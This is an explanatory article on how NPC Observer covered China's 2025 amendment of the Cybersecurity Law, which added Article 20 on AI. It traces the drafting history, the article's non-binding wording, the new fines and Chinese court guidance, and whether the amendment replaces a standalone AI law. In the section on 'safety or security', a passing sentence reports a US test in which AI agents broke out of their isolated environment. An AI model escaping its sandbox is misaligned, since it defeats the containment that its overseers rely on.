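# NPC Observer on the 2025 amendment of China's Cybersecurity Law and its article on AI

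## What is NPC Observer, and how does China amend a law?

On 28 October 2025, China's national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, a 2016 statute on the security of computer networks, and added an article on artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) presents the change as a framework for both the safety and development of AI. The government had planned a separate AI law since 2023, but none had passed by November 2026, so the new article raised the question of whether it replaces the planned law.

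NPC Observer is an English-language website and newsletter that covers China's legislature, which is made up of two bodies. The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 delegates and meets once a year, usually in March. Its Standing Committee (NPCSC) has 175 members and meets for a few days roughly every two months. The NPCSC passes most Chinese laws, including this amendment.

### The site and its author

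Changhao Wei founded NPC Observer in October 2016 and became a fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center in 2021. In *About NPC Observer Monthly*, Wei says the site aims to help English readers understand the Chinese legislature and promises never to add a paywall. The site is nearly one person's work. Of the twelve newsletter issues that NPC Observer Monthly lists from late May to the end of December 2025, nine are credited to Wei alone and three to Wei and Taige Hu. Its readership is respectable for such a narrow subject. In *Year in Review*, Wei and Hu (2025) counted 35 posts on the main site that year and almost 128,000 pageviews, with the Cybersecurity Law among the seven most viewed law pages.

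Those law pages are the most useful part of the site for anyone tracing a bill. A typical one, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists who drafted and who submitted the amendment, where it stood in the legislature's plans, and when each consultation and reading took place, with links to the official texts. Further down, it records the law's original enactment, including the 2016 vote (154 to none, with one abstention). The page has no commentary; for that, Wei links to an article in China Briefing, a business publication.

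Before each NPCSC session, the site also publishes a "Session Watch" that previews the bills on the agenda. The one for the October 2025 session appeared after the legislature's leaders set the agenda on 15 October, nine days before the session opened. The site's monthly calendar looks slightly further ahead and is worded more cautiously. *NPC Calendar June 2026* (2026) separates the bills that the NPCSC "is expected to review" from those that are only likely to return.

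Wei started the newsletter in June 2023. Each monthly issue recaps the previous month and usually discusses one topic at more length. Wei says the format allows a more casual or tentative treatment than the main site, without in-depth research every time. NPC Observer's description of the Cybersecurity Law's AI article as the first statutory provision on AI governance comes from one of these recaps, not from a researched post on the main site. In the same issue, *October 2025*, Wei (2025) mentions a general policy of no longer writing about draft legislation, then breaks it to discuss part of a new environmental code. The main site still announces drafts and previews them before sessions, but readers who want Wei's view of a bill will often have to wait until it has passed, and may get only a sentence or two even then.

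NPC Observer reduced its coverage in 2026. In *2025 Recording & Review Report*, Wei (2026) told subscribers in May that the Yale fellowship would end in July and that the newsletter would appear less regularly for the time being. The main site would still cover legislative sessions, public consultations and major breaking news, though perhaps more slowly. Wei paused the in-depth analyses and explainers. The site remained active over the summer, and NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) previewed a late-August session with ten bills on its agenda.

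### From a draft to a presidential order

The NPCSC could amend the Cybersecurity Law, which it had passed in 2016, without the full NPC. Under Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how China makes laws, the NPC handles "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions, and the NPCSC enacts and amends the rest.

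The lead drafter of a bill is most often an agency under the State Council (China's cabinet), one of the NPC's special committees, or the Legislative Affairs Commission, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*. The Commission is the NPCSC's professional staff of more than 200 unelected employees, who draft important bills and the legislature's plans, propose changes to pending bills, and speak for the NPCSC to the press. NPC Observer's *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (2018) notes that they outnumber the NPCSC's members and, unlike the members, all work full-time. Drafting can take years, as the drafters consult government bodies and private entities, revise the draft, and consult again. Some agencies also seek public comment on a draft before it goes to the legislature.

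The finished bill then needs a sponsor. The State Council, the Central Military Commission, the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office, the national anti-corruption commission and the NPC's special committees may all submit bills to the NPCSC, as may any ten of its members jointly. Their bills go to the Council of Chairpersons, a group of 16 made up of the NPCSC's chairperson, vice chairpersons and secretary general. The Council decides when the NPCSC meets, in effect sets the agenda, and decides when a bill comes to a vote. It can send a bill to a special committee first, or advise the sponsor to improve it before submitting it. The Council can also sponsor bills itself, as it did with the 2025 amendment.

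A delegation to the full NPC, or thirty delegates together, may also submit a bill at the annual session, but these bills seldom lead directly to a law. The session's presidium almost always refers them to a special committee, which reports back by the end of the year and may, for instance, recommend that a ministry consider the idea when drafting related legislation. Most of these bills contain no proposed legal text. Delegates submitted 226 in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades by Wei's count.

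Once a bill is on the agenda, it goes through three readings by default, each at a separate NPCSC session. Members should receive the draft seven days beforehand. At the first reading, the sponsor explains the bill to a plenary meeting and members discuss it in small groups. At the second and third, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on how it has changed the text, and the groups discuss the bill again. Only this committee may review and propose changes to every bill on the agenda. Between sessions, it works with the Legislative Affairs Commission to collect opinions and produce the next draft.

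Public consultation takes place between readings. Under Article 40 of the Legislation Law, the draft is published after the session with an explanation, and the public has at least 30 days to comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. Wei and Hu note that in 2025 the NPCSC passed the Private Economy Promotion Law after three quick readings, without the customary request for comment on the second draft. Some provisions also appear too late for public comment. When the NPCSC revised the Maritime Law in October 2025, a clause authorising countermeasures against foreign shipping restrictions first appeared in the draft for the final reading.

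Many amendments go through fewer than the default three readings. The NPCSC may vote after two readings if the parties concerned largely agree. It may vote after one if they agree and the bill is narrow or only amends an existing law, or in an emergency. The 2025 amendment had two readings, in September and October, although the law allows a single reading for an uncontroversial amendment. Using 51 bills from the 2018–2023 term, NPC Observer calculates that bills with three readings took about ten months on average from first reading to passage.

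Contested bills can take much longer. The property law went through seven NPCSC readings, the law on administrative compulsion six, and the securities law five, according to *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (Wan, 2026), an account by the director of the NPC's library. If a bill stalls for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation on it.

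A bill passes if a majority of all sitting NPCSC members vote for it, which means 88 votes when all 175 seats are filled. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. The President then signs an order promulgating the law. NPC Observer treats this as a formality because the President has no veto, though an act of the legislature is not a "law" in the constitutional sense without the order. The full text comes out by the next morning.

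The outcome of the vote is rarely in doubt. NPC Observer considers it fair to call the full NPC a rubber stamp, since it has never voted down an item on its agenda. In the NPCSC, only one bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, has ever failed to win a majority, though the NPCSC has quietly shelved four others. Bills do change before the vote, sometimes a great deal, as the 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations did. But the Communist Party requires the NPCSC to seek its leaders' instructions on major issues, and NPC Observer thinks the NPCSC is unlikely to depart from them. The drafting and the revisions between readings are therefore better places than the vote to learn why a clause is in a Chinese statute.

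### Legislative plans

Bills seldom arrive unannounced. Since 1993 each NPCSC has adopted a plan for its five-year term, which needs the approval of the Party's central leadership. The current one, which NPC Observer translated in full in September 2023, covers the term ending in 2028 and sorts projects by how ready they are:

| Category | What belongs in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe", due for submission during the term | 79 projects |
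| II | Bills to work on without delay and submit once conditions are ripe | 51 projects |
| III | Areas that still need research and debate | About a dozen broad areas |

The Cybersecurity Law is the last numbered project in Category I. AI is mentioned only in a general paragraph at the end of that category, not as a numbered project.

NPC Observer has given slightly different accounts of how much a place on the list means. In the post with the translation, it calls the plans non-binding guidelines. In a follow-up analysis, it places them between binding authority and recommendation, "though closer to the former". The second account fits the track record better, at least for Category I. On average, the two previous legislatures completed about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of their Category II projects, plus a handful from Category III or outside the plan. NPC Observer expected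 a similar output this time, which would be about 59 projects from Category I and 13 from Category II.

NPC Observer counts a project as "completed" if the NPCSC reviewed a bill on it, whether or not the bill passed. The 75% is therefore the share of projects that reached a first reading. The share enacted within the term must be somewhat lower, since 15 bills were still pending when the last term ended in 2023. Most projects that miss the deadline get another chance. Of the 50 projects that the last legislature never reached, the new plan dropped seven, and NPC Observer suspected that several of those were continuing in some other form.

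The Council of Chairpersons also approves an annual plan. The 2026 plan schedules 15 bills for continued deliberation and 19 for a first reading, and lists some backup projects. The annual plans are firmer than the five-year plan, but bills in them are still sometimes delayed. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law was in the 2024 plan but did not get its first reading until September 2025.

### Amendment or revision

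Chinese lawmakers can change a statute in two ways, which English reports often fail to distinguish. An "amendment" (修正) lists changes article by article and keeps the law's original effective date. A "revision" (修订) replaces the entire text and sets a new effective date. Revisions usually change more, and drafters may turn an amendment into a revision if the list of changes gets unwieldy. The five-year plan uses a word that covers both, which NPC Observer translates as "modification", so the plan did not specify how extensive the changes to the Cybersecurity Law would be.

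The 2025 changes to the Cybersecurity Law were an amendment, not a revision in the technical sense, though Xinhua refers to "the revised law" in its English report. The 2016 statute remains in force with its effective date of 1 June 2017, and only the changes took effect in 2026.

### What the Cybersecurity Law is for

Xu (2025), in *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability*, a note for a European Union advice service for small businesses, describes the 2016 law as a fundamental legal framework for cybersecurity. Its aims, listed in Article 1, include network security, national security, the rights of citizens and organisations, and the healthy growth of a digital economy and society. Article 2 applies the law to building, operating, maintaining and using networks within the People's Republic, which in Chinese legal usage means the mainland without Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. According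 to the introduction to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, network service providers, app developers and other users of computer networks have responsibilities under the law, and violations can lead to fines and other civil penalties. The law therefore covered companies that develop or offer AI over a network in mainland China before any amendment mentioned AI.

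## How did an article on AI get into the bill, and what did NPC Observer report?

The article on AI was added late, between the bill's two readings in the autumn of 2025. The Party's cyberspace office had published its first draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in September 2022, and for the next three years every published version dealt with penalties and with aligning the law with newer statutes.

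### Three years of drafts about penalties

NPC Observer's law page lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body, and the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission as the amendment's principal drafters. The Office also has a state name, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which most English reports use. The Office invited public comment twice before the bill reached the legislature, from 12 to 29 September 2022 and from 28 March to 27 April 2025.

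The 2022 draft set stricter liability for some violations and brought scattered penalties under common rules, according to Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. It also tied the Cybersecurity Law to two newer laws, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The draft came out more than two months before ChatGPT, when an AI clause would have been unexpected.

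The absence of an AI article from the March 2025 proposal is more significant, because generative AI was spreading quickly and the government had planned a separate AI law since 2023. According to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), China had about 250 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024 and 515 million by June 2025. Yet the changes that the law firm Hunton describes in *China Regulator Proposes Amendments to Cybersecurity Law* (2025) are again all to the liability provisions.

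The Council of Chairpersons submitted the bill to the NPCSC for its first reading on 8 September 2025. The bill had nine articles, according to a report in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, translated in *China-Portugal Ties* (2025), an issue of the newsletter Tracking People's Daily. Most of the articles graded penalties by the harm done. A large data leak counted as serious, and the loss of a critical system's main functions as especially serious. The bill also created liability for selling network equipment without the required security certification and added grounds for lighter punishment or none. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025) that the text mirrored the March draft.

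None of these summaries mentions AI, and neither does Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025). This alone is weak evidence that the first draft had no AI provision, because state-media reports on bills condense the official explanation, which is itself a selective summary of the draft, as NPC Observer (2025) warned in an update on the September session. The legislature's own report of 24 October is better evidence. In it, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee proposed *adding* a provision on AI, which implies that the first draft had none. A timeline attached to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) also puts the change between the two drafts, but it is weaker evidence because it is AI-generated.

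### The announcement and the official reasons

Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced the AI article at a press conference on 23 October 2025, the day before the second reading. The state broadcaster's report, CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), has Wang listing four main changes since September:

- fuller guiding principles for cybersecurity work
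- new content on the safety and development of AI
- a closer fit with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law
- further changes to the penalties

Wang called the AI article a "provision of principle" (原则性规定) that covers support for research and infrastructure as well as ethics and safety supervision. Wang said the bill took a "small incision" (小切口) approach, making narrow, targeted changes to the liability rules, while also responding to the needs of AI governance.

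China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) gives more of Wang's reasoning. Wang said that AI was driving a new technological revolution and would give "new momentum" to China's modernisation, but that new technologies had brought new challenges to cybersecurity and cybercrime was frequent. The article on AI, Wang said, would help balance development and security. These reasons explain why a government might want to legislate on AI, but not why the subject belonged in a bill about penalties or why it was added between readings.

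The Constitution and Law Committee reported that some NPCSC members, local authorities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI, by supporting innovation and by strengthening infrastructure and risk prevention, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The same text describes the consultation that followed the first reading, when the Legislative Affairs Commission sent the draft to provincial legislatures, central departments, some NPC delegates, research institutions and "grassroots legislative contact points". The committee then reviewed the draft article by article on 28 September, with officials from the cyberspace office present, and met again on 15 October.

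The committee named different petitioners for different changes. It attributed the new guiding principles and the personal-information clause to NPCSC members alone, and the tougher penalties to members, government departments and the public. It mentioned local authorities only for AI. It did not credit the cyberspace office with the idea of including AI, which fits with the office leaving AI out of both its drafts.

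This account is plausible but hard to check, because the committee did not say who made the requests about AI or how many there were. Insiders also tend to describe the legislature's work favourably. In its *NPC Calendar* (2025) for September, NPC Observer called a Commission official's explanation of the revision of a different law, on public-order offences, "necessarily biased and self-congratulatory", though still informative.

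The Party's leaders may also have been involved in adding the AI article. They typically approve important legislation by reviewing reports from the NPCSC's Party group, as NPC Observer explains, and they rarely disclose that they have discussed a particular bill. The committee wrote that the amendment as a whole would implement decisions of the Party's Central Committee, but it did not trace the AI article to a specific instruction. Such instructions seldom become public, so the omission is little evidence for or against the leaders' involvement.

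### Could the public comment on the AI article?

The NPCSC published the first-reading draft for comment on 12 September and closed the comment period on 11 October. Set beside the later steps, those dates leave little room for doubt:

| Date in 2025 | Step | What the public could read about the AI article |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Comment period opens | Nothing; the draft has no such article |
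| 28 September | Committee reviews the draft article by article | Nothing |
| 11 October | Comment period closes | Nothing |
| 15 October | Committee meets again | Nothing |
| 23 October | Wang announces the article | A summary in the press |
| 24 October | Second reading begins | Further press summaries |
| 28 October | NPCSC adopts the amendment | The final text, once it is already law |

So the public had no formal chance to comment on the article's wording. The committee may have settled on the idea as early as 28 September, while the bill was still open for comment, but it didn't publish a new draft. There was no further comment period after the second reading because the NPCSC passed the bill at the same session. Wei noted in the newsletter that other bills from that session went out for comment afterwards, until 26 November. The cyberspace office had held two earlier consultations,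 but neither of its drafts had an AI article.

The public could ask for something on AI, and if the committee's account is right, some people did. But they had no chance to say whether the resulting article was what they had in mind. Nothing suggests that the NPCSC broke its own rules. It published the draft it had for the usual 30 days and added the article afterward, much as it added a late clause on countermeasures to the Maritime Law at the same session.

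Drafting continued after Wang's summary. The provision in the committee's report of 24 October has one paragraph, while the adopted article has a second, on using AI and other new technologies for cybersecurity. NPC Observer lists a further report on suggested revisions, dated 27 October, so the second paragraph was probably added in the last days of the session. In its introduction, Geopolitechs gives the 24 October wording as that of the amended law, but it prints the adopted text further down.

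At the same late stage, the committee also proposed higher fines for selling uncertified network equipment and, in serious cases, the possible loss of a business licence. Companies that sell firewalls, for example, had more reason to want a say on these penalties than on a statement of principle about AI.

### What NPC Observer published

NPC Observer followed the bill from the first reading to the vote, mostly through notices, previews and documents. The "Session Watch" of 26 August put cybersecurity first in its headline. The coming session had 16 bills on its agenda, the most of the term so far, according to the opening reproduced in NPC Observer's September calendar. This preview is the only item listed on the law page under the site's own coverage of the amendment.

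After the session opened on 8 September, the site posted an update on two late additions to the agenda, bills on ethnic unity and foreign trade. It also listed the bills it expected to pass that week. The Cybersecurity Law amendment was not among them, and it did not pass that week.

The site next published a notice of the public consultation, which also appears in the October edition of NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2025). The notice covered twelve bills. For five of them, including the cybersecurity amendment, the site linked a comparison chart as well as the draft and the official explanation, all in Chinese.

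In late September, the same NPC Observer calendar put the Cybersecurity Law amendment in the least certain group for the next session, the bills that the NPCSC "may" review. Within about a month, the bill had returned and passed, with a new article on AI.

The agenda was official by 15 October. NPC Observer again included cybersecurity in the headline of its preview, this time after public-interest litigation and community governance. The session had nine bills and was to start the day after a plenum of the Party's Central Committee ended. This preview came eight days before Wang's press conference, so NPC Observer could not use the official announcement of the AI article in either preview.

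Wei commented on the finished amendment in four sentences of the 18 November 2025 newsletter. Wei writes that the first amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in particular "the first statutory provision on AI governance", had already generated "a ton of analyses and commentaries". Wei then recommends one by China Briefing, links to a comparison chart in Chinese and gives the date the changes take effect. Most of the issue is about new laws on neighbourhood committees.

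The word "statutory" in that description limits the claim to laws passed by the legislature. Chinese agencies had issued their own rules on AI well before 2025. Wei offers no argument for the claim, presumably because it seemed uncontroversial, and Caixin also used "first-ever AI clause" in its headline the day after the vote. Wei claims only that the article is new, not that it is strong or that it settles how China will regulate AI.

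Wei's general policy of no longer writing about draft legislation helps explain why there was so little analysis before the vote, but it can't explain the brevity after the amendment became law. The likelier reason, which Wei hints at, is that plenty of others had already written about it. Still, the newsletter leaves out a point that would have suited NPC Observer well. Wei tells readers that the Maritime Law's countermeasures clause appeared only before the final reading, but doesn't mention that the AI article, adopted the same day, had a similar history.

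The law page, last updated on 28 November 2025, is more useful than the newsletter for working out that history. It has comparison charts for both of the cyberspace office's drafts and both readings, and links to the official explanation, the two committee reports and the presidential order. Readers of Chinese can use these to trace a clause from one version to the next. The page is less useful to others because the 2022 draft is the only version of the amendment with a link to an English text. The page gives a vote count for the original law but not for the amendment.

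## What does the new article say, and whom does it bind?

Article 20 imposes no duties on companies and very few on the government. In CSET's translation, the subject of both its paragraphs is "the state", and neither mentions the developers, providers or users of AI.

Under the article's first paragraph, the state "supports" research on basic AI theory and on key technologies such as algorithms. The clause names no ministry, budget or deadline, so it would be hard to show that the state had fallen short. The state also "advances" the construction of infrastructure, such as training data and computing power. An AI company can cite the infrastructure clause as a sign of official goodwill, but the clause gives it no right to data or chips and doesn't change the rules on which data it may use for training.

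The next two clauses look more like regulation. The state "improves AI ethical norms", but the clause doesn't require anyone to follow them. The state also "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". This doesn't require developers to assess their models, though it is easy to misread that way. The law uses quite different wording when it imposes such a duty. Under Article 40, operators of critical information infrastructure (power grids, banks, transport and the like) must test the security of their networks at least once a year and send the results to the authorities. Article 20 has no similar requirement for AI models.

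The paragraph ends with the state promoting "the application and healthy development of AI". The word "application" was added late. The wording proposed on 24 October, in Geopolitechs' translation, had only "healthy development".

Under the second paragraph, the state supports new approaches to cybersecurity management and the use of AI and other new technologies to protect networks. A bank may well use AI to detect intrusions, but this paragraph doesn't require it to, or relax its other duties if it does.

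Article 20 belongs to a chapter called "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", where most provisions are of this kind. It is vague even by that chapter's standards. Article 17 uses "shall" to require the State Council and the provincial governments to take steps such as increasing investment, while Article 20 names no body and does not use "shall". The supervision would presumably fall to the agencies in Article 9: the cyberspace authorities, the telecommunications regulators and the police.

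The law doesn't penalize a breach of Article 20 either. None of the articles in its liability chapter (Articles 61 to 75) refers to Article 20. A few apply to any violation of the law, such as Article 75 on civil liability for harm to others, but Article 20 requires nothing of companies, so they can't violate it. Article 74 comes closest to a sanction because it subjects cyberspace officials who neglect their duties to discipline, but using it against an official for not "advancing" computing power would be hard to justify.

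Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, came to much the same view before the amendment took effect. It found that the article shows strategic intent but contains no detailed policies or means of implementation. The legislature's spokesperson had called the article a "provision of principle", and the text fits that description.

### Safety or security?

English versions of the article differ on one important word. The Chinese *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". CSET and Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translate the law's phrase *anquan jianguan* (安全监管) as "security supervision". Xinhua's English report, *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), uses "safety supervision".

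The words "safety" and "security" suggest different policies to readers who follow debates about AI. "AI safety" usually means preventing models from causing harm, including by escaping human control. "Security" suggests protection against hackers or threats to the state. Someone who has read only Xinhua's version might conclude that China has put AI safety into statute, while a reader of only CSET's might think the clause is about protecting computer systems.

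The rest of the law supports reading the word as "security". The same Chinese word is in the law's title, and a new Article 3 requires cybersecurity work to follow the "holistic approach to national security". Article 76 defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and their data intact, confidential and available. Under that definition, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice over a secure network would not be a cybersecurity problem.

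But the clause in Article 20 is about AI, and Chinese lawyers use *anquan* broadly in that context. Xie Yongjiang's *全民合力守护智能时代网络安全* (Legal Daily, 2026) discusses the article alongside deepfake fraud, poisoned training data, stolen models and a US test in which AI agents broke out of their isolated environment. So the word can cover loss of control, but its presence in the law is weak evidence that the drafters had that in mind.

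### The parts that do bind companies

Most of the amendment is about enforcement, as DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) points out to the firm's clients. China Daily's headline, *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025), fairly describes the publicity but not the amendment.

Sources differ on how many articles changed. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a legal note on the new law, describes a "14-article amendment". Xu counts four new articles and thirteen that the legislature changed or merged.

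The text supports Xu's four:

- Article 3, on Party leadership and national security (the Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国网络安全法* (2016), the original law, is now Article 4)
- Article 20, on AI
- Article 63, on selling uncertified equipment
- Article 73, on lighter penalties

The law grew only from 79 articles to 80, so three old ones must have disappeared through mergers. Whether thirteen articles changed depends on how one counts those mergers. The Library of Congress figure is probably the number of items in the amending decision, since one item can change several articles.

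The increase in fines is the change that matters for most companies. The table shows the fines, in yuan, for neglecting basic security duties. The old maximums come from the Library of Congress and the current tiers from Article 61.

| Situation | Ordinary network operator | Operator of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine before 2026 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Now: breach without further consequences | 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–100,000 |
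| Now: refusal to correct it, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 100,000–1 million |
| Now: severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million | 500,000–2 million |
| Now: exceptionally severe consequences | 2–10 million | 2–10 million |

In the two highest tiers, managers and staff who are directly responsible also pay fines of up to 200,000 yuan for severe consequences and 1 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones.

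The Library of Congress gives 2 million yuan as the new maximum fine for ordinary operators and reserves the 10 million maximum for critical infrastructure. That seems too narrow, because the top tier in Article 61 applies to breaches by either kind of operator, and the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions is only an example of an exceptionally severe consequence. Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, also gives 10 million as the maximum for network operators in general. However, an ordinary company would rarely cause damage severe enough for the top tier.

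The amendment also extends the law's reach abroad. The old Article 75 covered foreign attacks and similar activities only if they targeted critical infrastructure and had severe consequences. Its replacement, Article 77, covers any activity outside mainland China that endangers the country's cybersecurity. Merely offering a chatbot from abroad would not obviously do so. But if a foreign company's AI agent broke into a Chinese retailer's network, the authorities would no longer have to show that the retailer was critical infrastructure. They would still need to show severe consequences to freeze assets.

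The remaining changes align the law with newer statutes. A new paragraph in Article 42 requires network operators that handle personal information to also follow the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 71 leaves the penalties for many privacy violations to other laws, which Xu says avoids overlaps and conflicts. According to DLA Piper, the amendment raised this law's fines partly to match those in the data security and privacy laws.

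### A chatbot provider leaks its users' data

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot in mainland China. Its engineers learn of a flaw in the system but don't fix it, and intruders copy the phone numbers and chat logs of two million users.

The company is a "network operator", which includes anyone who provides network services. Article 23 required it to put someone in charge of security, guard against intrusions, back up and encrypt important data, and keep network logs for at least six months. Article 27 required it to have an emergency plan and address vulnerabilities promptly. Under Articles 42 to 44, it had to keep user information confidential and collect only what the service needed, and only with consent.

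Once the company discovers the leak, it must contain the damage, inform users and report to the authorities. Separate rules from the cyberspace office, in force since November 2025, set the reporting deadlines. As Inside Privacy explains, if a leak affects at least a million people, the company must file a first report within four hours and a full one within 72 hours. It must submit an analysis within 30 days after resolving the incident.

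Leaving the flaw unfixed breaches Article 27, and the law lists a large data leak as an example of a severe consequence. The company therefore faces a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan, and the people directly responsible face 50,000 to 200,000 each. Under the old law, the company would have paid at most 100,000. Article 61 punishes neglect of the security duties, so a leak alone isn't enough for this fine. A company that had met all those duties and still lost data to a previously unknown flaw would have a good defence. For mishandling personal information, Article 71 refers to the penalties in other laws, chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law.

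The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, agency rules issued in 2023, also apply to a public chatbot. As issued, they require the provider to protect what users type and the records of their use, and forbid it to collect unnecessary personal information. They set no fines of their own and refer instead to the Cybersecurity Law, the data and privacy laws and other statutes, which also apply to other online services. Where those statutes have no applicable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

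Article 20 adds nothing to this case. Without it, the company would have the same duties and face the same fines.

The 2023 measures are one of several sets of agency rules that bind AI companies in China. Others cover recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media. Another set, in force since 2025, requires visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and imposes duties on those who distribute it. A company will learn far more about its obligations for an AI product from these rules than from Article 20.

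### The article in use since January 2026

Zou, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, published one of the fuller readings of Article 20 in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, in September 2026. Zou reads the law as putting into statute principles that had been scattered across agency rules, in particular that development and security deserve equal weight. On this reading, the law does not fence AI off as a danger or exempt it from supervision as a privileged area.

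That is a reasonable account of the article's symbolic value. But Zou's discussion of duties and liability leaves out Article 20 and relies instead on the labelling rules and new guidance from the Supreme People's Court.

Other commentators make larger claims. Fang Yu writes in Legal Daily's *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革* (2026) that the article marks out the legal boundaries of AI governance, which is hard to accept because the article forbids nothing. Xie makes the more defensible claim that the article, together with the data and privacy laws, forms an upper-level framework with the agency rules beneath it.

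In a Legal Daily interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the article a "solid legal basis" for trustworthy and controllable AI. But Zhi also wants the requirements for algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment to move from agency rules to higher-ranking law over the next three to five years, which implies that Article 20 has not done this.

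The Supreme People's Court's guidance is a better test, because judges have to decide actual disputes. On 7 September 2026, the court issued 24 points on AI cases, published with *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The court notes that China has no dedicated AI law, so it set out to make full use of existing laws. It lists the Cybersecurity Law as a whole among them, and neither the preamble nor the first seven points mention Article 20.

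The main liability rules come from the Civil Code. Unless a law provides otherwise, a person harmed by AI has to show that the defendant was at fault. Judges weigh, among other things, how autonomous and transparent the system was and what its developer did to prevent harm. Making a recognisable digital replica of someone's face or voice without consent generally violates that person's rights.

If the chatbot in the example defamed someone, a provider that received proper notice and failed to act in time would be liable. A user who deliberately prompted the defamatory text would be liable too. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) adds that businesses may be liable if their algorithms charge customers different prices without good reason.

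The guidance also protects developers. They may generally train a model on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused or the training significantly affects their rights. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), people who release open-source code for free and disclose its functions and risks may escape liability. This balance resembles the one in Article 20, but the court reached it by adapting older law. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, describes the method in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) as translating existing rules for new situations rather than building a separate system.

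Agencies could still give Article 20 practical effect by issuing rules under it. Inside Privacy expected detailed regulations or technical standards to follow, as often happens with a framework law. Zou's article, written almost nine months after the amendment took effect, names no rule based on Article 20, and the labelling rules it discusses are older than the amendment. Agencies may have issued such a rule that Zou didn't mention.

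## Does the article take the place of a standalone AI law?

The article probably doesn't take the place of a standalone AI law. After passing the amendment, the legislature kept further AI legislation on its agenda, and in November 2026 an official at China's planning agency promised "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI. But the standalone law has made little visible progress since a ministry drew up an early draft, no later than 2024. When the amendment passed, there were decent reasons to think the government had given up on the law.

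### What NPC Observer has reported

NPC Observer has not taken a position on whether the article replaces a standalone AI law. Wei doesn't describe the amendment as a replacement in the November 2025 newsletter, the law page or a later update on the AI law. The site's coverage is still useful for following the separate law because Wei reads the year-end reports in which NPC committees respond to delegate bills.

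A group of delegates led by Fang Lan proposed an AI law in 2023. Wei (2024) reported in January 2024 that they were worried about safety, ethics and privacy, and wanted a law that would protect human rights, regulate AI ethics and set up a regulatory framework. The NPC's Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. The committee promised to urge the agencies to draft faster, so that an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

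By the end of 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was leading work on an AI law, had drawn up a "framework draft", Wei (2025) reports in *February 2025*. The same committee disclosed this in reply to another group, led by Fang Yan, which had asked for an AI law with stronger protection for state secrets and safeguards against AI-driven espionage. Wei gives no details of the draft, though the name suggests an outline more than a finished bill.

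In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (February 2026), Wei called the AI law "closely watched" but found no meaningful update on it in the committees' reports for 2025. The committees could have used these year-end reports to tell delegates that the Cybersecurity Law now covered what they wanted.

Officials do sometimes tell delegates that other legislation will cover the subject of a law they have proposed. When delegates proposed a separate law on trade secrets in 2023, the market regulator pointed to a coming revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and Wei took this as doubt that a separate law was necessary. A year later, the Constitution and Law Committee indicated that the new environmental code would cover two subjects on which delegates had proposed separate laws, and Wei concluded that there would be no separate laws. If a committee had written something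 similar about AI and the Cybersecurity Law, Wei would very likely have mentioned it. The lack of any such mention is therefore some evidence that the article does not replace a standalone AI law, though it also means that the committee had no progress to report.

### Where the plans put AI

NPC Observer has given two different accounts of AI's place in the legislature's five-year plan. In September 2023, it counted AI legislation as a Category I priority, up from Category III in the previous plan. In February 2025, Wei wrote that AI had appeared in the plan "as a research project". Wei uses the same label in that issue for laws on climate change and labour standards, both in Category III.

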